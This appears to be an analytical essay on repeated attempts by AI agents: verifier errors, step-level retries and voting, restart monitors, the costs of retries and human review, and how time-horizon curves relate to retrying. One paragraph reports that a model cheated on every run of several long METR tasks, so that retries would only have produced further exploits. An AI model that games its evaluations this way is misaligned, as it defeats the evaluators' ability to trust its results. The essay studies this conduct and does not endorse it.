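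Some attempts do damage, such as refunding the wrong order, before anyone can choose among them. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) avoids this by having a model predict what each action would do. The agent makes its attempts in this simulation, the simulator scores them, and the agent then carries out only the best-scoring one. On τ-bench, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 52% with one simulated attempt to 79% with 16.

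### Longer tasks and shared errors

Checking might get harder as tasks get longer, though there is little direct evidence. Long tasks have more requirements, so a verifier that rejects a result if any requirement fails has more chances to reject correct work. If it wrongly fails 1% of requirements, it will accept only about 60% of correct results on tasks with 50 requirements. But a wrong result on a long task may contain more errors, making it easier to catch. A verifier that catches each error half the time accepts 50% of results with one error and about 6% of those with four.

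METR's two code reviews weakly support the idea that checking gets harder. The human-written changes for the SWE-bench problems averaged about 17 lines, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were good enough to merge. In the 2025 study, the changes averaged over 500 lines, and none of the four that passed were good enough to merge. But four is a tiny sample, and the studies used different reviewers and mostly different models. METR suggested in a January 2026 note that agents with longer horizons would probably fail in more complex ways that take more human work to fix, but this was a judgment rather than a measurement.

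Wrong attempts at the same task can also share an error. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, so the model had cheated on every run of those tasks. Trying again would have produced another exploit. Similar faults also recurred across tasks in the 2025 study, where all four changes that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own and three had inadequate documentation. Retrying until the original tests pass won't fix faults that those tests don't check for, but an instruction or a second check aimed at those faults might.

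A judge repeats its errors too. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging 16 evaluations of each attempt instead of using one raised the judge's accuracy on pairs only from 74.7% to 77.4%. If its mistakes had been independent, a majority of 15 judgments would have been right about 98% of the time, so the judge must have been consistently wrong about many of the same pairs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved that repeated comparisons can turn a weak judge into a reliable one, but their proof assumes the comparisons are independent, so it doesn't apply to these repeated errors.

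Recurring verifier errors don't always make retries worse. Suppose the verifier accepts every wrong attempt on 10% of the tasks, because their tests have a gap, and rejects every wrong attempt on the rest. Its average false acceptance rate is still 10%. On tasks with an 8.3% success probability, eight attempts give a correct result 42% of the time and an accepted wrong one 9% of the time, compared with 34% and 42% when the errors are independent. Retries do less harm because, on tasks without the gap, the verifier rejects wrong attempts no matter how many the agent makes. On tasks with the gap, however, the user almost always gets a wrong result, usually on the first attempt.

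## Retrying a step instead of the whole task

An agent that makes a mistake at step 90 of 100 and restarts the task has to repeat 89 steps it had already got right, and it can fail at any of them the second time. If someone can check the work at intermediate points (checkpoints), the agent can instead return to the last one where the work was correct and redo only the steps after it.

### What each kind of retry achieves

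Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent must get all of them right, and each succeeds independently with probability $s$. One attempt at the whole task succeeds with probability $s^n$. With up to $k$ attempts, either at the whole task or at each step, the chances of finishing are

$$\text{whole-task retries: } 1 - (1 - s^n)^k, \qquad \text{step retries: } \big(1 - (1-s)^k\big)^n$$

In the second formula, a step fails only if all $k$ attempts at it fail, which has probability $(1-s)^k$, and the task succeeds only if all $n$ steps succeed. Both formulas assume that the user notices every failure. With step retries, the user has to notice a failure before the next step begins.

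If a task has 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, a single attempt at the whole task succeeds 13% of the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds about 43% of the time. If the agent instead gets up to four attempts at each step, the chance that a given step fails every time is $0.02^4$, or about one in six million, so the task succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

Step retries also take less work. They use about 102 steps on average, because only about two of the 100 steps need a second try. Allowing up to four whole-task attempts uses about 327 steps on average if each attempt runs to the end, or 142 if a failed attempt stops at its first error. Even then, the task fails more often than not. To reach a 99.9% success rate with whole-task retries, the user would have to allow 49 attempts.

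Checkpoints can be several steps apart. With a checkpoint every ten steps and up to four attempts at each stretch, the task succeeds 99% of the time and takes about 122 steps. With a checkpoint every 25 steps, it succeeds 90% of the time and takes about 156 steps.

The difference grows with the length of the task. At 98% per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 34 steps in one attempt. Four attempts at the whole task extend this to 91 steps, while four attempts at each step would extend it to over four million. The whole-task gain is 2.7-fold, the same as under Ord's constant failure rate, because $s^n$ is his model with steps in place of minutes.

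An imperfect verifier removes much of this gain, because it can accept a wrong result at every step. If it accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, the success rate can't exceed 80% on the 100-step task or 10% on a 1,000-step task, no matter how many retries the agent gets.

### Steps that the agent can never do

The four-million-step figure also holds only if the agent can do every step. Suppose one step in a thousand is beyond the agent's ability. A task of $n$ steps contains no such step with probability $0.999^n$, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The success rate can't exceed these figures, however many retries the user allows.

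The next table shows the chance of success when each attempt at a step has a 98% chance of succeeding. The first three result columns assume that the agent can do every step. All entries are calculated rather than measured.

| Steps | One attempt | Four attempts at the whole task | Four attempts at each step | Four attempts at each step, one step in 1,000 impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
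| 100 | 13% | 43% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

Retries remove the chance errors, but the success rate still falls as tasks get longer, at a slower rate that depends on how common impossible steps are. In this example, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 34 steps to about 690, a 20-fold gain. Without impossible steps, the gain would be more than 100,000-fold. Measuring the agent's average accuracy would not reveal this limit, because only one in twenty of its failures comes from an impossible step.

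Retrying can work for steps that are hard but not impossible. A step with a 10% chance of success per attempt needs 44 independent attempts to reach a 99% chance of at least one success, which is practical if the task has only a few such steps.

Restarting the whole task can sometimes succeed where retrying a step can't. If an agent chose an unsuitable software library early on, a later step may be impossible no matter how often the agent repeats it. After a restart, the agent might choose a different library. The ceiling in the table applies to both kinds of retry only when every route through the task includes an impossible step.

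### Experiments on step-by-step work

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to show how step accuracy limits the length of task a model can complete. Setting the success rate $s^n$ to one half gives $n = \ln 0.5/\ln s$, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, even though step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

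To test models on long but simple work, the group gave them a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Models that reason before they answer were not affected. Deleting older turns also helped, but only because the model needed nothing except the current total. When a model with this weakness retries a step, it should start from the current state of the work, without the record of failed attempts. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

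Another way to correct a step is to sample several answers and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that had to write out all the moves in one go rarely solved the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

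The group instead made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong.

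If the model gets a step right with probability $s$ and always gives the same answer when it is wrong, the right answer reaches a lead of $d$ votes first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^d}$$

At 99.9% accuracy per step, requiring a three-vote lead gives the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run succeeds 99.9% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the run would succeed only 34% of the time, but requiring a four-vote lead would raise this to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

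The full run had no errors, but it was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the method would succeed. Three votes settled almost every step, but one step took 18. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for that step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on one peg for the top one.

### When voting makes a step worse

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied voting at each step to a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 checkers of each color, the solution takes only 168 moves. The model, OpenAI's o4-mini, made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. When it erred, it usually picked the right move but wrote down the new board incorrectly, for instance by dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones.

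With 11 checkers of each color, the model solved the puzzle 14% of the time when it made one attempt at each move and 76% of the time with voting. With 12 of each color, it never solved the puzzle without voting and solved it 16% of the time with voting.

More votes would not have helped, because voting favors the most common answer. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by ten picks the right one less than 2% of the time. If a reliable verifier checked each attempt instead, eight attempts would complete the step 98% of the time. So the number of hard steps depends on how attempts are judged as well as on the agent.

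Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard steps by giving the model some context again. Whenever votes on a move disagreed, the model worked out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system took its votes from these longer sequences. This raised the success rate with 12 checkers of each color to 56%, but used about four times as many tokens as simple voting. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so a second model might get through steps where the first one repeats its mistake.

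### Why few long tasks divide this way

Both puzzles are unusually easy to divide into steps. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the current position contains almost everything the model needs to choose the next move. The steps are all small and of the same kind, and a program can check whether two answers match. Few jobs that take a person days have these properties. Someone who can describe a job this precisely can often write a program to do it, as with the Towers of Hanoi.

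Meyerson and colleagues chose the steps themselves, and they leave open how many important problems can be divided this way. In an early experiment, agents split multiplication problems into smaller ones and voted on each split. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split into shorter ones. A person making one move per second would need about 290 hours for the 20-disk puzzle, but by METR's definition the puzzle is a million one-second tasks, so solving it is no evidence of a 290-hour time horizon. By contrast, when an agent has to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster, an early design decision can affect everything that follows, and nobody may know whether it was right until hours later. For such tasks, the step-retry formula gives an upper limit that users will rarely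 get near.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Retrying only the failed step requires knowing which step it was. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's model, read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and identify the earliest error that led to each failure. Most of the tasks were research questions. In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure the timing, the median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run.

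In a run like this, returning to the point just before the error would save less than a fifth of the work, so step retries would lose most of the advantage they have in the formula. To keep that advantage, someone would have to catch the error soon after it happened.

The agents often had the information to do so. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven. Typically, an agent noticed that it was in a loop and changed its next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

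Wang and colleagues also concluded that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and they expected a restored agent to repeat the error.

These judgments are based on written records, since the group did not rerun the agents. A restored agent might write a different plan the second time, and how often it would depends on how strongly its failures are correlated. People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, and Claude chose the same step or a neighboring one in 59% of them.

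### Carrying work and feedback into the next attempt

A retry can keep some of the earlier work, or it can start over with a note about what went wrong. Either approach could help if it gives the agent new information, or do harm if it passes on the original mistake.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested both on a coding agent. Their study covers 194 runs on 19 SWE-bench Verified problems from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A separate program ran the hidden tests after each of the agent's actions, so the researchers knew when each run first reached a correct solution. The agent never saw the results.

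In one experiment, the agent started a new conversation whenever it produced three invalid responses in a row. It kept its edited files and received the original problem again, with a summary of its changes. None of the 20 runs with these restarts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without them, and the runs with restarts cost 57% more on average.

Jain and Vedam then tried to use failed work. They merged pairs of failed code changes into 19 combinations, none of which passed the tests. They also showed the model all the failed changes for a problem and asked for a new solution. The model made one attempt at each of four problems and failed every time.

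The four problems in these experiments were hard for the agent, and none of the retries included test results or other outside information. The failures are therefore weak evidence about retries in which a user passes on an error message from a test. They do suggest that an agent's own failed work is a poor guide when the agent can't tell which parts were wrong.

In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues told models to check themselves by recalculating the earlier total before each addition, with mixed results. This helped one family of models in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. Another family sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

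### When to stop a run and start again

If a user has a fixed budget, every call spent on a failing run is one that a fresh attempt can't use. A program that watches the run, called a monitor, could raise an alarm when the run seems likely to fail. Jain and Vedam give a formula for what such alarms are worth. Let $q$ be the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone, and $p$ the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor raises an alarm on a share $\tau$ of the runs that would fail and a share $\phi$ of those that would succeed. Restarting at every alarm changes the success rate by

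$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\phi\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts failing runs that a fresh attempt rescues. The second counts runs that would have succeeded but that the user abandoned for a fresh attempt that failed. Suppose half the runs would succeed and the monitor is right 90% of the time, both on runs that would succeed and on runs that would fail. With this same monitor, restarts raise the success rate by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and lower it by 5 points if a fresh attempt never succeeds.

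The formula applies to one task at a time, so correlated failures reduce the gain. Suppose a fresh attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If every task has a 50% chance of success, this monitor adds 20 percentage points. With the mix of tasks in the earlier GPT-5 example, it adds less than 7, because many of its alarms occur on tasks that a fresh attempt can't solve either.

The best time to restart also depends on when the agent usually finishes. Jain and Vedam recorded five attempts at each of seven problems by two models, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. From these records they calculated what would have happened if each attempt had stopped after 16 calls and a fresh one had used the remaining 14. The next table gives the results.

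| Model | Solved within 30 calls | With a restart after 16 calls | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 85% | +2.3 (0 to 6.9) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | 26% | −42.3 (−69.1 to −17.7) |

Luna, an OpenAI model, usually finished early, so the cutoff hardly hurt its results. DeepSeek's model often finished after the 16th call, so the cutoff ended many runs that would have succeeded. Luna's small gain came from a single failed attempt at one problem, and after Jain and Vedam added new problems, Luna's change over all 19 was −0.2 points.

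Allowing more calls did not help on the hardest problems either. The researchers gave Luna up to 60 calls on four problems that it had failed five times out of five, and none of the 20 new runs succeeded after call 30.

Jain and Vedam compared continuing with restarting at six points in the runs, but five attempts per problem were too few to show when restarting is better. Their statistical test was inconclusive for all 103 comparisons. They also tested only fixed cutoffs, on problems from a single library. They cite another system, FailFast-RestartSmart, which trains a monitor and lets the new attempt inspect or reuse the earlier edits. Its developers report that it saved money and solved more problems.

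### Whether a falling failure rate makes a fresh start costly

Ord and Hamilton's analysis of METR's data suggests that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Starting over would then seem to be an especially large setback, because it returns the agent to the part of the task where it is most likely to fail. The size of the setback depends on why the rate declines.

Suppose an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon is working on an eight-hour task. At the four-hour point, measured in human task length, a false alarm leads the user to stop the run, though the agent has made no fatal mistake. The table compares letting this run continue with starting again. The last two rows use the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, and all the entries are calculated.

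| Failure rate | Chance if the run continues | Chance after a fresh start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, the same for all tasks | 25% | 6% | 19 points |
| Falls during each task | 50% | 16% | 33 points |
| Constant during each task, but differs between tasks | 50% | 27% | 22 points |

The third row is possible because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve as a failure rate that falls during each task. With such a mixture, an agent that has got through four hours is probably working on one of the easier tasks, so a fresh attempt is also more likely to succeed. If each task's failure rate is constant, getting through four hours and then a new eight-hour attempt is as likely as getting through 12 hours in a row. The chance of success after a fresh start is therefore the 12-hour success rate divided by the four-hour rate, or 8.8% divided by 32%.

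Abandoning a sound run is a large loss in all three cases, but the loss is much larger than under a constant failure rate only if the risk of failure falls during each task. We can't tell from METR's curves whether it does, because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't follow single runs over time.

The early errors that Wang and colleagues found are some evidence that the risk of a fatal error falls as a run goes on. If the risk were constant, an agent that succeeds half the time would make its first fatal error a median of about 42% of the way through its failed runs. A median of 18% would require an agent that succeeds only about 2% of the time. But failed runs can continue long after the fatal error, which makes the error look earlier than it was. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for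 a reply.

Jain and Vedam write that a falling rate favors restarts, but they mean the rate at which unfinished runs reach a solution. If that rate falls, a run becomes less likely to find a solution the longer it goes without one, and a fresh attempt may have better odds. Both rates can fall at once, and the right choice then depends on whether the run is still sound. If it is, the user should let it continue. If it contains an error that the agent won't repair, stopping it loses nothing, and the next attempt should start from the last sound checkpoint if there is one.

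## What repeated attempts cost as tasks get longer

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$ per attempt, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once. To estimate what agents cost, people often take $p$ from a curve of success rate against task length and multiply $1/p$ by the price of an attempt.

Estimating the average number of attempts as $1/\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average success probability, gives too low a figure whenever tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The correct figure is the average of $1/P$ over the tasks, where $P$ is each task's success probability. For Huang's even mix of easy tasks ($P = 0.9$) and hard ones ($P = 0.1$), $1/\bar p$ predicts two attempts, but the easy tasks take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones take 10, which makes 5.6 overall.

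A few very hard tasks can account for most of the average number of attempts per task. If one task in a hundred has a success probability of 1 in 10,000, those tasks alone add 100 attempts to the average. If any task is impossible, the average is infinite, because the agent never stops trying.

The average number of attempts needed to complete a task can be infinite even when every task is possible. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution and attempts at the same task have correlation $\rho$, the average is finite only when $\bar p(1/\rho - 1) > 1$. At an average success rate of 50%, this requires a correlation below one third, but estimates from repeated agent runs range from 0.47 to 0.85. Real success probabilities may not follow a beta distribution near zero, so the true average may be finite, but most of the money is still likely to go to a few tasks if retries have no limit.

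A cap on attempts keeps the cost finite. The agent makes its second attempt only if the first failed, its third only if the first two failed, and so on, so with a cap of $K$ the average number of attempts per task is

$$1 + (1 - \text{pass@}1) + (1 - \text{pass@}2) + \dots + (1 - \text{pass@}(K-1))$$

### Cost per completed task

Huang studied this kind of capped retrying, where the agent starts fresh after each failure. The cost per completion is total spending, including spending on tasks the agent never solved, divided by the number of tasks it completed.

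Huang proved that retrying never lowers the cost per completion, provided that every attempt costs the same and attempts are independent given the task. The cost per completion stays the same if all tasks are equally hard, because extra attempts raise spending and completions in the same proportion, but it rises if some tasks are harder than others. With two attempts, it is $1 + \operatorname{Var}(P)/\text{pass@}2$ times the one-attempt cost, which is 27% higher for the mix of easy and hard tasks above.

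Huang estimated the size of the increase in practice from recorded agent runs. For each task, Huang took the runs in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success or at the cap, added up the costs, and averaged over the orders. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per problem. The costs per completion for two and three attempts are calculated from the other columns.

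| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Spending per task | Cost per completion | Cost of each added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The first attempt succeeded on 59.7% of problems, at $0.70 per completed problem. The second, third and fourth attempts succeeded only about 16%, 7% and 5% of the time, because the problems left after each round were harder. If every problem had the same 59.7% chance on each attempt, four attempts would have completed 97% of them, still at $0.70 each. Retries were also slightly more expensive, at about $0.48 compared with $0.42 for a first attempt, but most of the increase in cost per completed problem came from the falling success rate.

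Allowing four attempts raised the cost per completion by different amounts in different sets of runs. The median increase was 77% for 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings that Bjarnason and colleagues had run ten times on the same 500 problems. Huang had no dollar costs for these runs and counted every attempt as equally expensive. The median increase was 24% for four agents on 164 airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and the increase for OpenHands was 90%.

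Two of the three sets use the same coding problems, so they aren't independent evidence. The calculation also assumes that fresh retries would behave like the recorded runs, and it doesn't cover agents that receive feedback. The least certain number is the $10.14 cost of the last completions, because it depends on about 30 problems. With four runs per problem, a fourth attempt can add a completion only where exactly one run succeeded.

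All these costs assume that the agent can use the benchmark's tests to know when to stop, at no added cost. Simhadri (2026) compared ways of improving agents that use tools and, for the same reason, called the costs of one retry method optimistic lower bounds.

### Choosing how many attempts to allow

The last column of Huang's table gives the marginal cost, which is the extra spending from raising the cap by one attempt divided by the extra completions. If each attempt costs $c$ and the tasks that reach attempt $r$ have an average success probability of $\mu_r$, the marginal cost of attempt $r$ is $c/\mu_r$. Since $\mu_r$ never rises as failures accumulate, the marginal cost never falls.

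Allowing another attempt is worthwhile only if a completed task is worth at least the marginal cost of an additional completion. For the OpenHands agent, this means allowing two attempts if a user values a completion at $5, and three if they value it at $8.

Judging by the average cost per completion can lead a user to allow too many attempts. Suppose a completion is worth $2. Allowing four attempts costs an average of $1.32 per completion, but the second attempt already costs $3.02 for each completion it adds. After subtracting costs, the user gains $0.47 per task by allowing four attempts, compared with $0.78 by allowing one.

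The user can apply the rule one attempt at a time because the marginal cost keeps rising. If attempts aren't independent or their costs change, a third attempt could be worthwhile even when the second isn't, so the user would have to compare the total gain at every cap on attempts.

### Moving to another task after a failure

Someone with many tasks can move on to a new one after a failed attempt. Meir and colleagues proved that this produces the most correct results from a given number of attempts. They also showed that if there is always another task, each solved task takes $1/\text{pass@}1$ attempts on average. The common estimate is therefore correct for a user who moves on after every failure, but too low for one who keeps trying until each task is done.

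The number of attempts an agent needs can depend heavily on whether it moves on after a failure or keeps trying the same problem. Meir and colleagues measured this using 250 recorded runs of a coding agent on each of 266 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The agent's pass@1 was 14.4%. To solve 10% of the problems, it needed 182 attempts if it moved on after each failure, and 6,448 if it worked on each problem until it was solved. To solve 25%, it needed 922 and 16,165 attempts, respectively.

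Few users would let an agent fail the same problem 250 times, so a fairer comparison uses a low cap on attempts per problem. At the completion rates in Huang's table, an agent with 1,000 attempts would complete 597 problems if it tried 1,000 different problems once each. If it tried each problem up to four times, it would cover about 486 problems and complete 340.

Moving on to another task is useful only if that task is worth about as much. A company with a backlog of small bugs can easily do this, but someone who needs one particular month-long project finished can't.

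### Computing and review on longer tasks

Longer tasks cost more because each attempt is more expensive and a larger share of attempts fail. In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) combined these effects in a simple model that compares an agent with a person paid $150 an hour. The model assumes the agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, close to the best measured at the time. The agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at $0.22 per step, with a surcharge on long tasks because the agent's input grows.

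That surcharge reflects how agents use tokens. Smith (2026) reports in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that agents can use 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that most of the cost is for the text the model reads. An agent usually rereads the record of its earlier steps at every new step. In Stakenborg's model, an attempt at a 40-hour task costs $950, 54 times as much as an attempt at a one-hour task.

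With a constant failure rate, the agent succeeds on a 40-hour task once in 256 attempts. The agent's expected cost is $243,000, compared with $6,000 for the person. The agent is cheaper on an eight-hour task ($597 against $1,200) but more expensive on a 16-hour task ($3,286 against $2,400).

Stakenborg updated the model a day later, after a comment from Ord. If the failure rate declines as in a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.7, a 40-hour task takes about 20 attempts instead of 256.

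Each of those attempts also needs checking. In the original model, checking cost 15% of the person's hourly rate for at most four hours, so no more than $90. That is far too little if someone has to read 20 attempts at a week's work. The next table assumes that a reviewer paid $150 an hour spends a fifth of the task's length on every attempt. It uses the same prices without the surcharge for long tasks, and all entries are calculated.

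| Human task length | Attempts, constant rate | Attempts, declining rate | Computing, declining rate | Review, declining rate | Cost of a person doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 2.6 | $370 | $630 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | 4.8 | $1,350 | $2,290 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 8.0 | $3,370 | $5,750 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 256 | 20 | $13,700 | $23,400 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 65,536 | 125 | $176,000 | $300,000 | $12,000 |

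Review makes up 63% of the agent's cost at every task length, because review and computing costs both grow in proportion to length. With the declining rate, the agent is cheaper than the person for tasks of up to about 10 hours. If computing were free, that limit would rise only to about 17 hours. Doubling the agent's horizon would raise the limit to about 20 hours at the same prices.

The five-hour horizon is now out of date, but the number of attempts needed depends only on the ratio of the task's length to the horizon. At the same prices, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would need about 20 attempts for a 320-hour task, and would cost less than the person for tasks of up to about 80 hours.

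Checkpoints can reduce these costs. Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times the person's to between one and two times. The estimate includes a charge for each handoff between pieces and applies only to tasks that divide cleanly.

### What recurring failures add

The model gives every task of a given length the same chance of success and treats attempts as independent. Correcting these two assumptions raises the cost per success.

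Zhao proved that a logistic curve with a slope of 1 can come from a mix of tasks whose failure rates are each constant but differ from task to task. If it does, the average number of attempts is two for tasks at half the agent's horizon, compared with the 1.5 that $1/\bar p$ gives, and infinite for tasks at the horizon.

A cap on attempts keeps the number finite, but the cost is still much higher than in the model. On 40-hour tasks, a single attempt by the agent with the five-hour horizon succeeds 5.1% of the time. If it is allowed 20 attempts per task and all the tasks are equally hard, it completes 65% of them, at about 20 attempts per completion. If success probabilities instead follow a beta distribution with a correlation of two thirds, it completes 12%, at about 150 attempts per completion. At the prices in the table, each completed task then costs about $285,000, compared with $37,000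 when all the tasks are equally hard.

The correlation could be much lower on tasks this far beyond an agent's horizon if the agent has a small but similar chance of success on all of them. Stakenborg also notes that failed attempts often contain useful work, so finishing a result that is 70% complete may take a person less time than starting over. That would lower the cost, and recurring failures matter less if the user plans to hand the work to a person after one or two attempts.

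### When a person should take over

Human review can make retries expensive even on short tasks. If someone had to spend six minutes checking each attempt by the OpenHands agent, at $100 an hour, each attempt would cost about $10 more. The first attempt would then cost $17 per completion, and the second, third and fourth would cost about $66, $150 and $220 per additional completion.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes review time in its estimates of how much time AI saves. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess an AI's draft, at a cost of $86. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, GPT-5 drafts one in about 4.5 minutes, and graders rated its drafts better than the expert's work 39% of the time.

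GDPval estimates that an expert who reviews one AI draft, and does the whole task alone if it isn't good enough, works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the expert instead asks for new drafts until one is good enough, the expected time is $(M + R)/w$, where $M$ is the time to produce a draft, $R$ the time to review it and $w$ the share of drafts that are good enough. This gives 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as without AI.

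The formula for repeated drafts is the $1/p$ estimate with review included, so it assumes that each new draft has the same 39% chance of success, however many the expert has already rejected. A second draft takes 113.5 minutes to produce and review and saves 404 minutes if it succeeds, so it is worth requesting only if its chance of success is above 28%. If the correlation between drafts were two thirds, that chance would be 13%, and the expert should take over after the first rejection. The advice is the same for any correlation above about 0.28. The correlation between GDPval's drafts may be lower than that, but every estimate from repeated runs of agents is higher.

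The expert may be able to build on a rejected draft instead of starting over. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that if rejected drafts needed almost no further work, one draft per task would make the work 3.56 times as fast. Even if drafts were instant, the speedup could not exceed about 3.7, because reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the whole task. Both limits assume that the expert's review never makes a mistake.

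## Do single-attempt curves understate or overstate what agents can do?

METR's success curves show the average chance that a single attempt passes an automatic check. This understates what agents can do for users who can easily retry and recognise a good result, but overstates it for users who get only one try, can't quickly check the work, or have vaguer tasks than those in a benchmark.

### The argument that the curves understate agents

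The argument that single-attempt curves understate what agents can do rests on four claims: attempts cost little compared with human labour, someone can recognise a success, a failed attempt does no harm, and a good share of failures are due to chance. If any of these is false for a task, extra attempts help much less or not at all.

Kwa and colleagues at METR compared the cost of agent runs with the cost of paying an expert $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. They found that "more than 80% of successful runs cost less than 10%" of what the expert would cost, so ten such runs would cost less than the expert. They concluded that there was plenty of room to spend more on computing, and suggested best-of-k as one way to do so. Raising the token limit for each run would have helped little, because most models' success rates levelled off far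 below it.

However, that comparison covers only successful runs, by models from early 2025 or before, and a user also pays for the failures. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, David Rein of METR told host Daniel Filan that METR's runs, which had a limit of about 8 million tokens, cost at least ten times less than a person with the right expertise. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive. The earlier calculation with review costs is consistent with this, since the agent was cheaper than a person only for tasks up to about twice its horizon. Attempts are therefore cheap for tasks near the agent's horizon but not for much longer tasks, which would need the most attempts.

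Recognising a success is easy on METR's tasks because a program scores them. When a person has to score a run, the best case is a quick review by someone who knows the work. Kwa and colleagues timed people scoring runs on problems in METR's own code, and every problem was quicker to score than to solve. The code's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a run, and outside contractors took 8.

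But the maintainers needed the agent least, since they could solve several of the problems themselves in five minutes, less time than two reviews at 3.5 minutes each. The contractors had more to gain but were worse judges. Their scores correlated with one another at only 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.9 for the maintainers. A user can get around this by asking for work that a program can check, such as code with tests or a formal proof, but much work doesn't come in that form.

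A failed attempt does no harm in METR's suite because every run has its own copy of the task environment. Kwa and colleagues call the tasks "unpunishing", meaning that very few of them penalise a single mistake. Users can often get the same protection by letting the agent work on a copy and accepting the result only after a check, as most programmers already do. This doesn't help when the task requires acting on the world, for example by sending an email or using up a laboratory sample.

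The claim about chance is the weakest of the four. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is at least 0.47 in every study that allows an estimate. Agents sometimes fail repeatedly even on tasks that look trivial. Three models from 2024 made about 30 attempts in total at one of METR's internal problems, which was to write simple comments in ten Python files, and never succeeded, although a maintainer did it in less than five minutes.

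A defender of the argument can reply that a recurring failure may still be easy to fix. METR's March 2024 guidelines for evaluators separate "spurious" failures, which a little training or a better scaffold would fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. An agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent has failed spuriously, even if it does so on every run. METR tells evaluators to repair such failures or count them as successes, because users of a widely available model may try many approaches. This is a good reason to think that single-attempt curves understate what agents can do, but the extra successes come from changing the agent, and repeating the same attempt would not reveal them.

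Where all four claims hold, the earlier estimate for GPT-5 suggests that eight attempts would make the horizon two to four times as long.

### The argument that the curves overstate agents

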